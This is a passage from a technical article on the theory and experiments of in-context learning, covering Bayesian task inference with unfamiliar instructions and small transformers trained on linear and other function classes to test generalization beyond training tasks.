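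The conclusion also depends on what counts as a task. If training led a model to treat "some number of euros a day" as one family with an adjustable rate, and to give rates near 3 a positive prior probability, then five examples would be enough to find the rate. People who knew the entire training text could still disagree about which description fits the network. Tong and colleagues acknowledge a similar point, that optimal predictions on the training distribution do not identify a particular division into latent tasks.

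### Instructions that training never paired with the task

Tong and colleagues extend the theory to prompts in which the task is known but the instruction is unsupported, such as "revert" for writing a reply. For the intended task $t^*$ and a rival $t$, the posterior odds are

$$\frac{p(t \mid z)}{p(t^* \mid z)} = \frac{\pi(t)}{\pi(t^*)} \cdot \frac{p(i \mid t)}{p(i \mid t^*)} \cdot \frac{p(x \mid t)}{p(x \mid t^*)} \cdot \prod_{n=1}^{N} \frac{p(x_n, y_n \mid t)}{p(x_n, y_n \mid t^*)}$$

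The four factors come from the priors, the instruction $i$, the new input $x$ and the $N$ demonstrations (the worked examples in the prompt). If there is a single instruction, adding demonstrations changes only the last factor.

Tong and colleagues distinguish seven prompt formats because prompts can repeat an instruction or vary it. The right-hand column gives their results for an idealised Bayesian predictor.

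| Instruction | Example | Error as demonstrations increase |
|---|---|---|
| Supported, stated once | "Classify ticket priority" above the demonstrations | Falls exponentially |
| Supported, repeated | "task: sentiment" in every record | Falls exponentially, but the copies add no evidence |
| Supported, varying | "sentiment" in one record, "tone" in another | Falls exponentially, and each wording can add evidence |
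| Unsupported, stated once | "revert" to mean "reply" | Falls exponentially under an added assumption |
| Unsupported, repeated | A private label, "Atlas", in every record | Falls exponentially under the same assumption |
| Unsupported, varying | "triage_acme", then "route_7G" | Falls if the demonstrations outweigh the labels |
| Supported, with some corrupted copies | "sentimnet" in a few records | Falls if the demonstrations outweigh the corruptions |

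For supported instructions, they prove that once $N$ is large enough,

$$\left| M(y \mid z) - p(y \mid x, t^*) \right| \le \beta e^{-\alpha N} + \varepsilon_M$$

where $M$ is the actual model. The proof first notes that the ideal predictor's error is at most the total posterior of the wrong tasks. If every pair of tasks produces distinguishable demonstrations, each new demonstration favours the intended task on average, so the odds of every rival shrink exponentially. The rate $\alpha$ is half the average evidence per demonstration against the hardest rival to exclude, which leaves some slack for chance. The constant $\beta$ collects the factors that don't depend on $N$. The last term, $\varepsilon_M$, is the largest gap between the actual model and the ideal predictor, and more demonstrations don't reduce it.

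An unsupported instruction makes the denominator $p(i \mid t^*)$ zero. Applied literally, Bayes' rule would then rule out replying after a single "revert", however many emails and replies followed. Tong and colleagues therefore replace the instruction's ratio with a finite number. Suppose this number is 1,000 in favour of undoing, the priors are equal, and each demonstration favours replying by a factor of ten. Three demonstrations then make the two tasks equally probable, and five make replying 100 times as probable as undoing.

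Using a different unfamiliar label in every demonstration is a bigger problem, because the labels' effects multiply. If the rest of each demonstration favours the right task by a factor of 10 and each label favours the wrong task by a factor of 5, each demonstration still favours the right task by a factor of 2. If the label's factor is 20, each extra demonstration makes the prediction worse.

The finite number comes from an assumed extension of the theory. A network represents an instruction as an array of numbers called its embedding. Tong and colleagues draw a straight line from the embedding of a familiar instruction to that of the unfamiliar one, and use a transformer to score each task at every point along the line. They prove that standard transformer components are smooth enough for the scores to stay finite all the way to the unfamiliar instruction.

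But smoothness doesn't determine the value at the end. Tong and colleagues show this with a polynomial that is zero at every supported embedding and one at the unsupported embedding. Adding a large multiple of it to a predictor's output score leaves the predictor's outputs on any training data unchanged, but can change its response to the new instruction by any amount. This is the same two-predictor problem, with instructions in place of weekend invoices. Tong and colleagues also note that any finite number would give the same exponential rate. The theorem establishes that evidence that keeps accumulating eventually outweighs a fixed handicap. Whether a real network treats an unfamiliar instruction as a fixed handicap is an empirical question.

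### How closely trained models follow the theory

Tong and colleagues measured the gap between small transformers' predictions and those of ideal predictors. The tasks were addition, subtraction and multiplication modulo 17 (keeping only the remainder after division by 17). They trained five models with supported instructions and moved the instruction's embedding away from a familiar one in small steps, with 1 to 64 demonstrations in the prompt.

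When the new instruction was a quarter as far from familiar instructions as they typically are from each other, the largest difference in probability averaged between 0.06 and 0.13. At four times the typical distance, it was 0.53 with one demonstration and 0.56 with 64. A gap of over 0.5 makes the bound very weak, so the theorem is informative for instructions close to known ones but much less so for the unfamiliar instructions that motivate it.

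Even without an instruction problem, trained networks learned more slowly from demonstrations than the ideal predictor. In another modular-arithmetic experiment, about a quarter of the demonstrations distinguished the three tasks and the rest fitted all of them. After 16 demonstrations, the ideal predictor gave 1.2% of its posterior to wrong tasks, while the transformers' task error averaged 29%. After 64, these figures were about one in 100 million and 4.8%. As predicted, the transformers' error fell with more demonstrations and with more informative ones.

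A further experiment tested whether a network treats copies of an instruction as one piece of evidence. Every demonstration was "0 and 0 gives 0", which fits all three tasks, so only the instructions could distinguish between them. In models trained on prompts with varying numbers of distinct instructions, each additional distinct instruction shifted the log-odds between subtraction and addition by about 0.0003, while the number of copies had no detectable effect. This matches the assumed pattern. However, given the stated likelihoods, exact inference should shift the log-odds by about 2.6 for each instruction that favours subtraction instead of addition, so the transformers apparently made very little use of the instructions.

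The training text of Qwen3-235B, an open-weight large language model from Alibaba, is private, so Tong and colleagues used mismatched symbols as a stand-in for unsupported instructions. They gave the model between 1 and 50 demonstrations of three-digit addition, followed by a fixed question whose answer was 1345. When every demonstration used "×" for addition, as in "123 × 456 = 579", the model's probabilities for the correct digits were unstable at first but recovered as demonstrations accumulated. When the symbol varied between "×", "/" and "−", the probabilities stayed low and erratic even in long prompts. A smaller Qwen3 model showed the same pattern.

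This agrees with the distinction between one repeated mismatch and many different ones. However, the experiment used only one question, and its symbols have strong established meanings, unlike a private label such as "Atlas". A model might reinterpret an unknown word more easily than a familiar one.

Tong and colleagues gradually blended the embedding of "Perform addition modulo 17" into that of "Perform subtraction modulo 17" in Qwen3-4B and measured how much the log probability of the correct sum changed per unit of distance. The change averaged 3.7 in the first quarter of the path, 20.7 in the middle half and 7.5 in the last quarter. The model was therefore fairly stable near a familiar instruction, with a steep transition further out. The rate of change followed a similar pattern on a second path, which led to an artificial endpoint rather than a meaningful instruction.

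The choice of demonstrations mattered more than their number in a test where models had to name the sport associated with a country. With eight demonstrations that pointed to one rule, such as the country's distinctive traditional sport, Qwen3-235B was right 60% of the time. With eight that fitted several rules, it was right 20% of the time, compared with 27% with two. This fits the theory, in which ambiguous demonstrations provide little evidence. A companion test on people associated with companies fits the theory less well, because accuracy with clear demonstrations fell from 94% with two to 85% with eight.

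### A learned procedure instead of a list of tasks

The rival view is that the network has learned a general procedure for fitting the examples in its prompt. Researchers have mostly studied this view with linear regression, in which each example has inputs $x_i$ and an output $y_i = w \cdot x_i$ plus noise. Each task is defined by an unknown weight vector $w$, and the network must predict the output for a new input.

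One candidate procedure is gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts an estimate of $w$ in the direction that reduces the error fastest. If the estimate starts at zero and the procedure minimises half the average squared error over $\ell$ examples, the first step gives

$$\hat{w} = \frac{\eta}{\ell} \sum_{i=1}^{\ell} y_i x_i$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Linear attention, a simplified version of the operation by which a transformer combines information across its prompt, can compute this kind of sum directly. Another candidate is ridge regression, which finds the $w$ that minimises the squared error plus a penalty $\lambda$ times the squared length of $w$.

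With a single input, the ridge estimate is $\sum x_i y_i / (\sum x_i^2 + \lambda)$. For the five invoices in the late-fee example, $\sum x_i y_i = 1{,}500$ and $\sum x_i^2 = 500$. With $\lambda = 10$, the estimate is 2.94 euros a day, close to the true rate of 3, whereas inference over the two listed rules gave 2 euros. A network that learned ridge regression could therefore handle a rate that never occurred in training, as long as the rule was still a daily rate.

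The two accounts overlap, because the ridge estimate is also what Bayesian inference produces if the noise is normal and the prior over $w$ is a normal distribution centred on zero, which gives every rate positive density. So the disagreement is partly about whether a network trained on a finite list of tasks behaves as if it had learned the list or a smooth distribution around it. Experiments with small transformers can test this by varying the length of the list.

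A learned procedure can have its own assumptions. Ruiqi Zhang, Spencer Frei and Peter Bartlett found in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2024) that a trained linear-attention model handles new regression tasks but fails under covariate shift. A simplified calculation shows why. With one input variable, the model multiplies the average of $x_i y_i$ by a number $m$ fixed during training. Suppose all delays in training were 10 days, so $x_i^2$ is always 100 and the correct $m$ is 1/100. For a rate of 3 euros, the average of $x_i y_i$ is 300, and the model recovers $300/100 = 3$, as it would any other rate.

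If the prompt instead lists 20-day delays at 3 euros a day, the average of $x_i y_i$ is 1,200 and the model estimates 12 euros a day, four times the correct rate. The rule hasn't changed, and the examples determine it exactly. Least-squares regression would divide by the average of $x_i^2$ in the prompt, which is 400, and get 3 again. The failure comes from using a single linear layer with a fixed $m$, so it needn't occur in a network that can compute the scale of the inputs from the prompt. But it shows that a model can succeed on new tasks without having learned a procedure that works for all inputs.

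### Which training tasks prepare a model for new ones

Several recent results relate success on new regression tasks to the distribution of the training tasks. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* derives the error of a simplified linear-attention model exactly, in the limit of many dimensions. The training and test tasks have weight vectors from two bell-shaped distributions with covariance matrices $C_{\text{train}}$ and $C_{\text{test}}$, which describe how much the tasks vary in each direction. One part of the error is

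$$e_{\text{misalign}} = \frac{1}{d}\,\mathrm{tr}(C_{\text{test}}\,\mathcal{K})$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\mathcal{K}$ is a matrix that depends on the training setup. When the training set is large enough, $\mathcal{K}$ is provably smallest in the directions where training tasks varied most. Test tasks that vary mainly in rarely trained directions therefore have a high error.

A simpler measure, $\mathrm{tr}(C_{\text{test}} C_{\text{train}}^{-1})$, illustrates the effect. If training tasks have a variance of 4 in one direction and 1 in another, and the test tasks have the same variances, the measure is 4/4 + 1/1 = 2. If the test variances are swapped, it is 1/4 + 4/1 = 4.25. In both cases the test tasks are within the support of the training distribution, and only their frequencies differ.

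In a two-layer transformer with nonlinear components, the new measure had a rank correlation of 0.99 with error across test distributions, and the simpler measure had one of 0.96. This result is therefore stronger evidence that alignment matters than that the exact formula is right. In the analysis, adding more training tasks reduced the error when training and test tasks were well aligned, but could increase it when they were badly aligned. With few training tasks, it was sometimes better to concentrate them in fewer directions than the test tasks covered.

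*How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2026) compares task distributions with light and heavy tails. A heavy-tailed distribution gives much more probability to extreme tasks. For example, the chance of a value more than 5 away from zero is about 6 in 10 million for a standard normal distribution, but about 1.5% for a Student's t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, a common heavy-tailed distribution.

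Azizian and Hasan find that task distributions with heavier tails make it easier to select the right task when the test distribution shifts, plausibly because unusual tasks start with a higher prior. But heavier tails also worsen generalisation from limited training data. Their main error bound shrinks with the square root of the number of training tasks $N$. It requires the task distribution to have a finite moment of order $q$, and it holds with probability $1 - \delta$ only if $\delta \ge N e^{-q}$. Distributions with heavier tails have fewer finite moments, which makes this condition harder to meet. For 1,000 training tasks and 95% confidence, $q$ has to be at least 10, which a t-distribution satisfies only with more than 10 degrees of freedom. A different bound covers the remaining cases. They also tested the trade-off on random processes, including some that drift back towards a mean.

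*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* models the shift between training and test tasks as an angle between the subspaces that contain them. (A subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent through the origin.) If the training tasks come from a union of several subspaces, a single-layer linear-attention model can generalise to all the angles between them, including regions where the training distribution has zero probability. If the training tasks come from a single Gaussian, the model doesn't generalise in this way, and its error depends on the angle. The paper reports that these results also hold for models such as GPT-2.

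Consider an idealised case in which training contained tasks that depend only on a delivery's weight and tasks that depend only on its distance, but none that depend on both. For fixed example inputs, the linear model's prediction is linear in the task vector, so if it is exactly right for every weight-only and distance-only task, it must also be right for their sums. Ideal Bayesian inference over the training tasks would give every such sum a posterior probability of zero, because its prior probability is zero. That result is a theorem about the ideal predictor. A trained network can do better or worse than the ideal predictor on tasks outside the training distribution, and here it does better because the new tasks happen to satisfy the additivity assumption.

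### Conditions that are possible but very improbable

A condition with a small positive probability doesn't have the zero-prior problem, but the prompt may have a more probable explanation than the one the user intended. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) discusses this problem for prompts that describe a hypothetical situation to get a useful prediction about it. A good predictor continues a text based on the most likely explanation of how that text came to exist. For example, a user might write a prompt that looks like the opening of a research paper far better than anything people have written. The most likely author of such a paper may be an advanced AI system, and the user may not want a prediction of what that system would write.

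Suppose a prompt contains a notice that, starting Monday, forty people must sign every invoice, and asks for the next step. Assume a real rule like this has a prior probability of one in a million, and a joke about office bureaucracy has one of one in 1,000. If both are equally likely to produce this notice, the joke is 1,000 times as probable as the real rule. The model may then continue with a punchline when the user wanted the name of the next signatory.

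Further evidence can reverse this. If each additional detail is ten times as likely under a real rule as under a parody, three details make the two explanations equally probable and five make the real rule 100 times as probable. But the details have to distinguish a real rule from a parody. A list of forty names and job titles is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone writing a careful parody would include it too. The same applies to a statement that the notice is genuine, if parodies often contain such statements.

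## Small transformers trained on known sets of functions

The theory leaves open whether a trained network can solve a task that had zero probability in training. Testing this requires knowing exactly which tasks the training data contained, which is nearly impossible for a model trained on the web. Many researchers therefore train small transformers from scratch on sequences of numbers they generate themselves.

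### How the experiments work

The experimenter first picks a function class, a set of functions with the same form. The most common choice is linear functions, $y = w \cdot x$, with a different weight vector $w$ for each task. Suppose the tile importer uses many hauliers, each with its own rates per kilogram and per kilometre. Each haulier is a task, in which the inputs are a delivery's weight and distance and the output is its price.

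For every training sequence, the experimenter draws a weight vector, draws some random inputs, computes the outputs and writes them in order as $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$ and so on. The transformer $T$ predicts each output from the pairs before it, and training lowers the average squared error:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{w}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big(T(x_1, y_1, \dots, x_{k-1}, y_{k-1}, x_k) - y_k\big)^2\right]$$

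The next sequence comes from a different haulier, so a model that had stored only one haulier's rates would do badly. A model does better if it works out the rates from the prompt.

After training, the experimenter freezes the weights and tests the model on functions that were not in the training set. Many predictors fit the training data equally well, and this test shows which kind the model learned. The experimenter can leave out individual functions, a region of a class, or an entire class, and the results depend heavily on this choice.

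### Early results

Shivam Garg and colleagues introduced this design in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022). *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Garg's models trained on linear functions solved new linear problems about as well as least-squares regression, the standard method. *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026) adds that Garg's models matched the best task-specific algorithms on more complex function classes. The test functions were new but came from the same distribution as the training functions, so they were within its support.

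Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, limited training to a fixed list of $M$ weight vectors. They kept the total number of training sequences constant, at 256 × 500,000 = 128 million, and varied only the length of the list. With normal noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and every task equally common, the ideal Bayesian estimate is

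$$\hat{w} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i \, e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}$$

where $E_i$ is the total squared error of task $i$ on the examples.

When trained on up to about 64 tasks, the transformers closely tracked this estimate and couldn't solve new tasks, but with enough training tasks they could. Raventós and colleagues point out that this required deviating from the ideal predictor for the training list. In their smaller models, the change came at about $2^{11.5}$, or 2,900, tasks. Beyond that, the learning curves resembled those of a model trained on an unlimited supply of tasks, and training four times as long made little difference. *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) puts the threshold in the main experiments at roughly 16,000 to 33,000 tasks.

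Later work found similar transitions elsewhere. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports them consistently across several settings, including one with balls and urns. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), reaching comparable performance took more training tasks when problems had more dimensions. The models in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) could memorise only some of their training tasks once there were more than about 256, and an extrapolation suggests they would memorise none if there were more than roughly 5,000.

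Raventós's new tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks. Wang and colleagues argue that this shift is too mild to show that a model can adapt to a new distribution. In the haulier example, a model trained on many rates between 1 and 3 euros per kilogram might be tested on 2.17. A rate of minus 2 would be a harder test because it falls outside that range.

In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (2023), Steve Yadlowsky, Lyric Doshi and Nilesh Tripuraneni trained models on several function classes at once. According to Wang and colleagues, these models identified the right class when the prompt's function came from one of those classes, but did poorly on extreme versions of the training functions and on weighted averages of functions from different classes.

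### Training on part of a sphere

Chase Goddard and colleagues left a whole region of tasks out of training in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* Their tasks were linear functions of ten inputs with weight vectors of length 1, so each task is a point on the unit sphere in ten dimensions. They trained only on tasks within an angle $\phi$ of a chosen pole. These tasks form a cap that covers half the sphere when $\phi$ is 90 degrees and all of it at 180 degrees.

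They trained twelve transformers, with caps from 15 to 180 degrees in steps of 15. Each had ten layers and saw about 7.4 million sequences. They tested the models on narrow bands of tasks at increasing angles from the pole, with about 50 examples in each prompt. The furthest band began at 175 degrees, where the weight vectors are almost exactly opposite the pole. If the haulier at the pole charges 1 euro per kilogram, the opposite haulier pays the customer 1 euro per kilogram.

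If a model falls back on the nearest task it knows, at an angle $\gamma$ from the correct one, its expected squared error with the inputs in this experiment is

$$\|w - w'\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos\gamma$$

Goddard and colleagues treat using the nearest known task as the best that an ideal Bayesian predictor could do outside the cap. For the task exactly opposite the pole, the nearest task in a 120-degree cap is 60 degrees away, which gives an error of 1, the same as always predicting zero. For a 15-degree cap, the nearest task is 165 degrees away and the error is 3.9.

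Models trained on caps smaller than about 120 degrees performed well inside the cap and worse outside it. With larger caps, the error was low at every test angle, including those left out of training. When Goddard and colleagues added noise with a variance of 0.25 to the outputs, the transition moved to about 135 degrees. Models generalized partially even below the transition, since those trained on caps of 45 degrees or more already did better than the ideal Bayesian predictor at the far end of the sphere.

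The angle of the cap predicts the transition better than the share of tasks that training covered. Goddard and colleagues found the transition at about 120 degrees in both three and ten dimensions, although a 120-degree cap covers 75% of the sphere's surface in three dimensions and about 94% in ten. A 105-degree cap in ten dimensions covers about 78%, but that wasn't enough for the transition. They offer no theory of why it comes at 120 degrees.

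The models on either side of the transition also differed inside their caps. With few examples in the prompt, the specialised models beat least squares, which can't determine ten weights from fewer than ten examples. A model biased toward weights close to the pole can make a good guess from far fewer. With long prompts, the 15-degree model did worse than least squares. The general models performed much like least squares, except that their error never fell to exactly zero after ten noiseless examples.

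Goddard and colleagues also varied the number of training tasks from 4 to 2,048, training 480 models. Some models failed on new tasks inside the cap, some succeeded only inside it, and some succeeded everywhere. The cap angle a model needed depended on the number of tasks, so neither measure of diversity was sufficient alone. Memorising tasks can't explain the best results. If 2,048 tasks are spread at random over the whole sphere, the nearest one to a new task is typically about 32 degrees away, and using it in place of the new task gives an error of 0.3. Goddard and colleagues counted a model as generalising well outside the cap only if its error was below 0.04.

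The transition occurred at about 120 degrees in models with two, three and ten layers. The number of dimensions didn't affect the angle either, although it does affect how many tasks a model needs. But 120 degrees isn't a constant of in-context learning, because other function classes had transitions at different angles. The angle was about 135 degrees for a classification task. For functions computed by a small neural network, it was about 60 or 135 degrees, depending on how Goddard and colleagues drew the network's weights.

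These results contradict the strong form of the claim that a prompt can only select a task from training. The models solved the tasks outside the cap even though those tasks had a prior probability of zero. But all the tasks, inside and outside the cap, were linear.

### Function classes that training left out

Wang and colleagues changed the form of the function instead. They trained three GPT-2 models from scratch, each on one class of functions of 20 inputs, and then tested each model on all three classes. The classes were linear functions, quadratic functions, and functions computed by a two-layer neural network with ReLU units. The quadratic functions had the form $y = w \cdot x^2$, where $x^2$ squares each input separately. A ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

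Each model reached nearly zero error on new functions from the class it was trained on. On the other classes, its error approached that of an ordinary model from its training class, fitted to the same examples by gradient descent. So a transformer trained on linear functions treated a quadratic function roughly as if it were linear with unknown weights.

If a delivery company charges the square of the weight, deliveries of 1, 2 and 3 kilograms cost 1, 4 and 9 euros. The straight line through zero that best fits these prices has a slope of 36/14, or about 2.57 euros per kilogram. It predicts about 26 euros for 10 kilograms, but the correct price is 100. The problem was worse with Wang's inputs, which were as often negative as positive. The best linear fit to one of the quadratic functions predicts zero for every input, and more examples can't improve it.

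The linear and quadratic models also made an error typical of the methods they seemed to use. Their error on unfamiliar classes peaked when the prompt contained exactly 20 examples. A linear function with 20 weights can fit 20 examples exactly, even when the outputs come from a function that isn't linear. The fitted weights can then become very large and give very inaccurate predictions for new inputs. More examples stabilise the fit. This peak is stronger evidence than the similarity of the error curves alone that the networks were carrying out something like regression.

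Wang and colleagues tested whether training on more tasks would help models generalise to new classes of functions. They trained models on up to a million linear functions, far more than Raventós's threshold, and tested them on quadratic functions and ReLU networks. None of the models generalised to these classes. Training on many tasks can apparently help a model handle unseen functions from the same class, but not functions from a different one.

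Wang and colleagues also trained a model on all three classes together and tested it on four others: square roots, cubes, sums of a linear and a quadratic function, and networks with smooth sigmoid units instead of ReLUs. On each, it did about as well as the model trained only on ReLU networks, which was always the best of the three single-class models. The mixed model seems to have used the known class that best fitted the prompt, which they call a low-test-error preference.

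They explain it with an idealised Bayesian predictor trained on a mixture of linear tasks. The prompt multiplies the predictor's odds of one training component over another by $e^{\Psi_\mu + \Psi_w}$. The term $\Psi_\mu$ shifts the odds towards the component whose inputs resemble those in the prompt, and $\Psi_w$ shifts them towards the component whose function fits the outputs better. The claim about $\Psi_w$ is their own theorem, but one of its conditions, read literally, requires the matrix $x_i x_i^\top$ for a single example to have no eigenvalue below 1. This is impossible when the input has two or more dimensions, because the matrix then has an eigenvalue of zero. The condition makes sense if it refers to an average over examples. In numerical tests of the idealised predictor, components with lower error got higher weights, so the conclusion may well hold more widely than the proof.

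### Known rules with unseen labels

In earlier experiments, Pan and colleagues replaced the usual labels in a classification task with arbitrary symbols, and language models learned to use them. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model does this by finding an earlier example similar to the new input and copying its label, rather than by learning a new task.

They tested this with artificial words, each represented by a row in a numbered table. In one experiment, a hidden linear function gave every input a score. The label's row number was 0.4 times the score, rounded down, plus an offset $s$ that stayed the same throughout a prompt. If $s$ is 3,000, inputs with scores of 3 and 4 both get label 3,001. A model that has learned to group inputs by score can copy the label from one to the other, even if label 3,001 never appeared in training.

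Three models were trained on different offsets: 100 to 200, 100 to 1,000, and 100 to 2,000. Only the model trained on the widest range did well on offsets between 3,000 and 3,100. Training on many labels had apparently taught it to copy labels in general. But when Wang and colleagues replaced the linear scoring function with a quadratic one, the widest range gave no advantage, and the models failed even when the correct label was in the prompt.

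The tile firm's use of "ironing" for a second signature gives a familiar action an unfamiliar label. By this account, a model could learn the word from earlier messages because it can already recognise requests for signatures. This would still be useful in-context learning, and it would produce a pairing that training never contained, but it wouldn't show that the model had learned a new way to sort invoices.

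### The check on Llama models

Wang and colleagues ran a related test on Llama-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from Meta. They assigned words to ten labels using a random linear function of the first 30 numbers in the model's internal representation of each word. Llama's accuracy stayed close to 10%, the rate for random guessing. It did much better when the same ten word-label pairs repeated throughout the prompt, so that it could answer by copying. Llama-2-7B showed the same pattern.

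Llama's failure is weak evidence about new rules in general. The random function used 300 weights and had no meaning in ordinary language. Llama also had to base its answer on 30 of the 4,096 numbers that represent a word inside the network, and nothing in its training would have taught it to single them out. As a control, Wang and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model on a similar problem with a smaller table of words, and it succeeded. A transformer can therefore learn this kind of problem in training, but novelty may not be the only reason Llama failed.

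In another test, Llama-3-8B had to give answers spelled backwards, such as a word's antonym with the letters reversed. The model tended to reverse the word in the question instead. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a preference for the more common task, but the model may have failed to combine the two steps of finding the answer and reversing it.

Llama's results were better when it had to choose among familiar rules. A rule could sort sentences by sentiment, topic or location, with meaningless strings such as "RqF" as labels. As the prompt got longer, Llama's answers increasingly followed the rule used in the examples.

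### Extending a class and adding a new one

Goddard's and Wang's results are compatible if their models learned something close to a regression procedure. A procedure that estimates the weights of a linear function from examples can work for weights in any direction, so it can succeed outside the cap, but it still produces a linear function when the examples are quadratic. The same procedure would solve the quadratic problem if the network squared the inputs first, but squaring doesn't help with the linear functions it was trained on.

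A model trained only on linear functions would contradict this reading if it learned quadratic functions from its prompt with an error well below that of the best linear fit. So would a model trained on many classes if it learned another class better than any function from its training classes could fit it. Wang's mixture contained only three classes, so it isn't a strong test of what a much wider mixture could do. It would also count against this reading if models trained on varied tasks failed on functions from the same class as those tasks.

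Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, trained a GPT-2 model on linear functions of 20 inputs, but drew the weight vectors only from two five-dimensional subspaces. With long prompts, the model solved tasks that combined directions from both subspaces, as the theorem for linear attention predicts. It failed on tasks that used the ten directions absent from training. When a task's weight vector lay at an angle $\theta$ from the training directions, the error levelled off near the predicted $10\sin^2\theta$. At 30 degrees this is 2.5, compared with 10 for a model that always predicts zero.

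These failures all occurred within the linear class. Suppose the inputs always included the floor number for a delivery, but no haulier in training charged by floor. A model could learn to ignore that number. If a new haulier charged 5 euros a floor, its prices would still be linear, but the model would then have no working way to estimate that rate. Goddard and colleagues describe a similar failure in work by Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), who tested linear tasks at right angles to those in training.

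It is therefore not enough for a test task to belong to a known class. Kwon and colleagues compare Goddard's results with Wang's and propose that a test task has to lie within the span of the training tasks, meaning that it is a weighted sum of them. This explains the failures on new directions, but it can't be the full explanation for nonlinear transformers. Goddard's model trained on a 15-degree cap failed outside it, even though the cap contains ten independent directions and so spans the entire ten-dimensional space. The results may differ because Kwon's training tasks pointed both ways along every direction, while a small cap is one-sided. Training has to vary the relevant components widely enough that a specialised solution doesn't work as well as a general one.

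Kwon and colleagues also tested nonlinear functions. They trained one model on multiples of a single cosine wave and another on multiples of three different waves, with only one wave in each training function. The first model's error rose as the test functions moved away from its wave. The second had low error on sums of all three waves, even though it was never trained on a sum. This is more hopeful than Yadlowsky's failures with weighted averages. It is also more hopeful than Wang's result with a mixed model, which was trained on linear and quadratic functions separately but did no better on their sums than the ReLU model.

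The functions may have been easier, since each had a single input and only three unknown coefficients. Another possible explanation is that training on three waves taught the model to interpolate between nearby examples. With 150 examples of a smooth curve between 0 and 1, a model can predict new points this way without working out any coefficients. Testing the model on a fourth wave would help separate the explanations, but Kwon and colleagues tested only combinations of the three.

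*Transformers as In-Context Samplers* (2026) contains a possible counterexample. Its model was trained on points from the outline and eyes of a drawn face. When the prompt contained points from a smiling mouth, which was absent from training, the model generated new points along the mouth's curve. The mouth could be a new class of shape, or the model could have learned to produce points near those in its prompt, which would make the mouth another instance of the same task. Whether the mouth counts as a new class depends on what procedure the network learned, which the results so far don't establish.

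This makes the distinction less useful for prediction. Linear and quadratic functions are separate classes in Wang's experiment, but both belong to the broader class of weighted sums of inputs and their squares. A flexible class can also approximate functions outside it, which is why Wang's ReLU model did better than the others on square roots and cubes, although it hadn't learned either as a separate class. A model trained on very flexible functions may have little need for a truly new one.

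These tests all changed the function but kept the inputs similar to those in training. A model can also fail on a familiar function when the inputs are new. Deng and colleagues analyse a one-layer transformer and show that it does no better than random guessing if the new inputs share no direction with those in training. Goddard and colleagues restricted the training inputs to a cap while drawing tasks from the whole sphere. They again found a transition to good performance on inputs outside the cap, at about 105 degrees, but the transition was much noisier.

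### What these experiments leave open about models trained on the web

These small transformers are not trained on language, so the experiments only cover learning from examples. A language model might fail to infer from twenty examples that a haulier's price is the square of the weight, but still apply the rule correctly when the prompt states it. The small models also have to output a number immediately, whereas a language model can write down intermediate steps.

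The angles and thresholds from these experiments don't transfer to web-trained models either. The experiments measure how different two tasks are by the angle between their weight vectors. There is no agreed way to measure an angle between translating a letter and approving an invoice, and Goddard and colleagues acknowledge that similarity is unclear for more general tasks. We therefore can't say whether a web-trained model is on the specialised or the general side of a transition, or whether it has a single transition, since it might generalise widely on arithmetic and narrowly on legal rules.

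Web text contains many more kinds of functions than the one to three classes in a typical experiment, along with explanations of how to use them. Training on linear functions alone doesn't require a model to learn to square its inputs, but a language model's training text includes squares in textbooks, computer programs and price lists. Wang's negative results therefore don't imply that a language model would fail on quadratic functions. Other researchers have reported that large language models learn various linear and nonlinear functions from examples. Wang and colleagues reply that the training text may have included statistical data with similar functions. They may be right, but without access to the text, neither side can show whether the functions were new to the model.

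## Experiments on new combinations of familiar parts

Unlike the small regression models, a model that writes out intermediate steps can try to solve a task absent from its training data by carrying out familiar steps in a new order.

The number of such tasks grows very quickly. Suppose the tile importer's clerks know ten operations, such as converting a price to euros, rounding it and adding a late fee. If operations can repeat, there are 10⁵ = 100,000 procedures with five ordered steps. Training might contain 300 of them, so over 99% would have zero probability in training. But there are only 50 pairings of an operation with a place in the order, and 300 random procedures would almost certainly include them all. A model that had learned every operation in every place, and could chain them, could carry out all 100,000 procedures.

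### How many training tasks are enough

Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, prove that about $D \ln(100DT)$ randomly chosen training tasks are enough for task generalization, where $D$ is the number of operations available at each step and $T$ is the number of steps. For ten operations and five steps, this is 86 tasks out of 100,000.

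So few procedures could suffice because 86 random ones are very likely to include every operation in every place. Each has a 10% chance of putting a given operation in a given place, so the chance that none of them does is $0.9^{86}$, or about 0.012%. There are 50 combinations of operation and place, so the chance that training lacks at least one is at most 0.6%.

The theorem concerns an idealised learner with unlimited examples of each training task. The learner also needs examples of the new task that show the result of every step, and different operations must produce distinguishable results. Abedsoltan and colleagues used parity tasks to test whether an ordinary transformer behaves like this learner. Each input is a row of zeros and ones, and each task has a secret set of positions. The answer is 1 if an odd number of the digits at those positions are 1, and otherwise 0. The prompt contains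 solved examples for one secret set, and the model has to give the answer for a new input.

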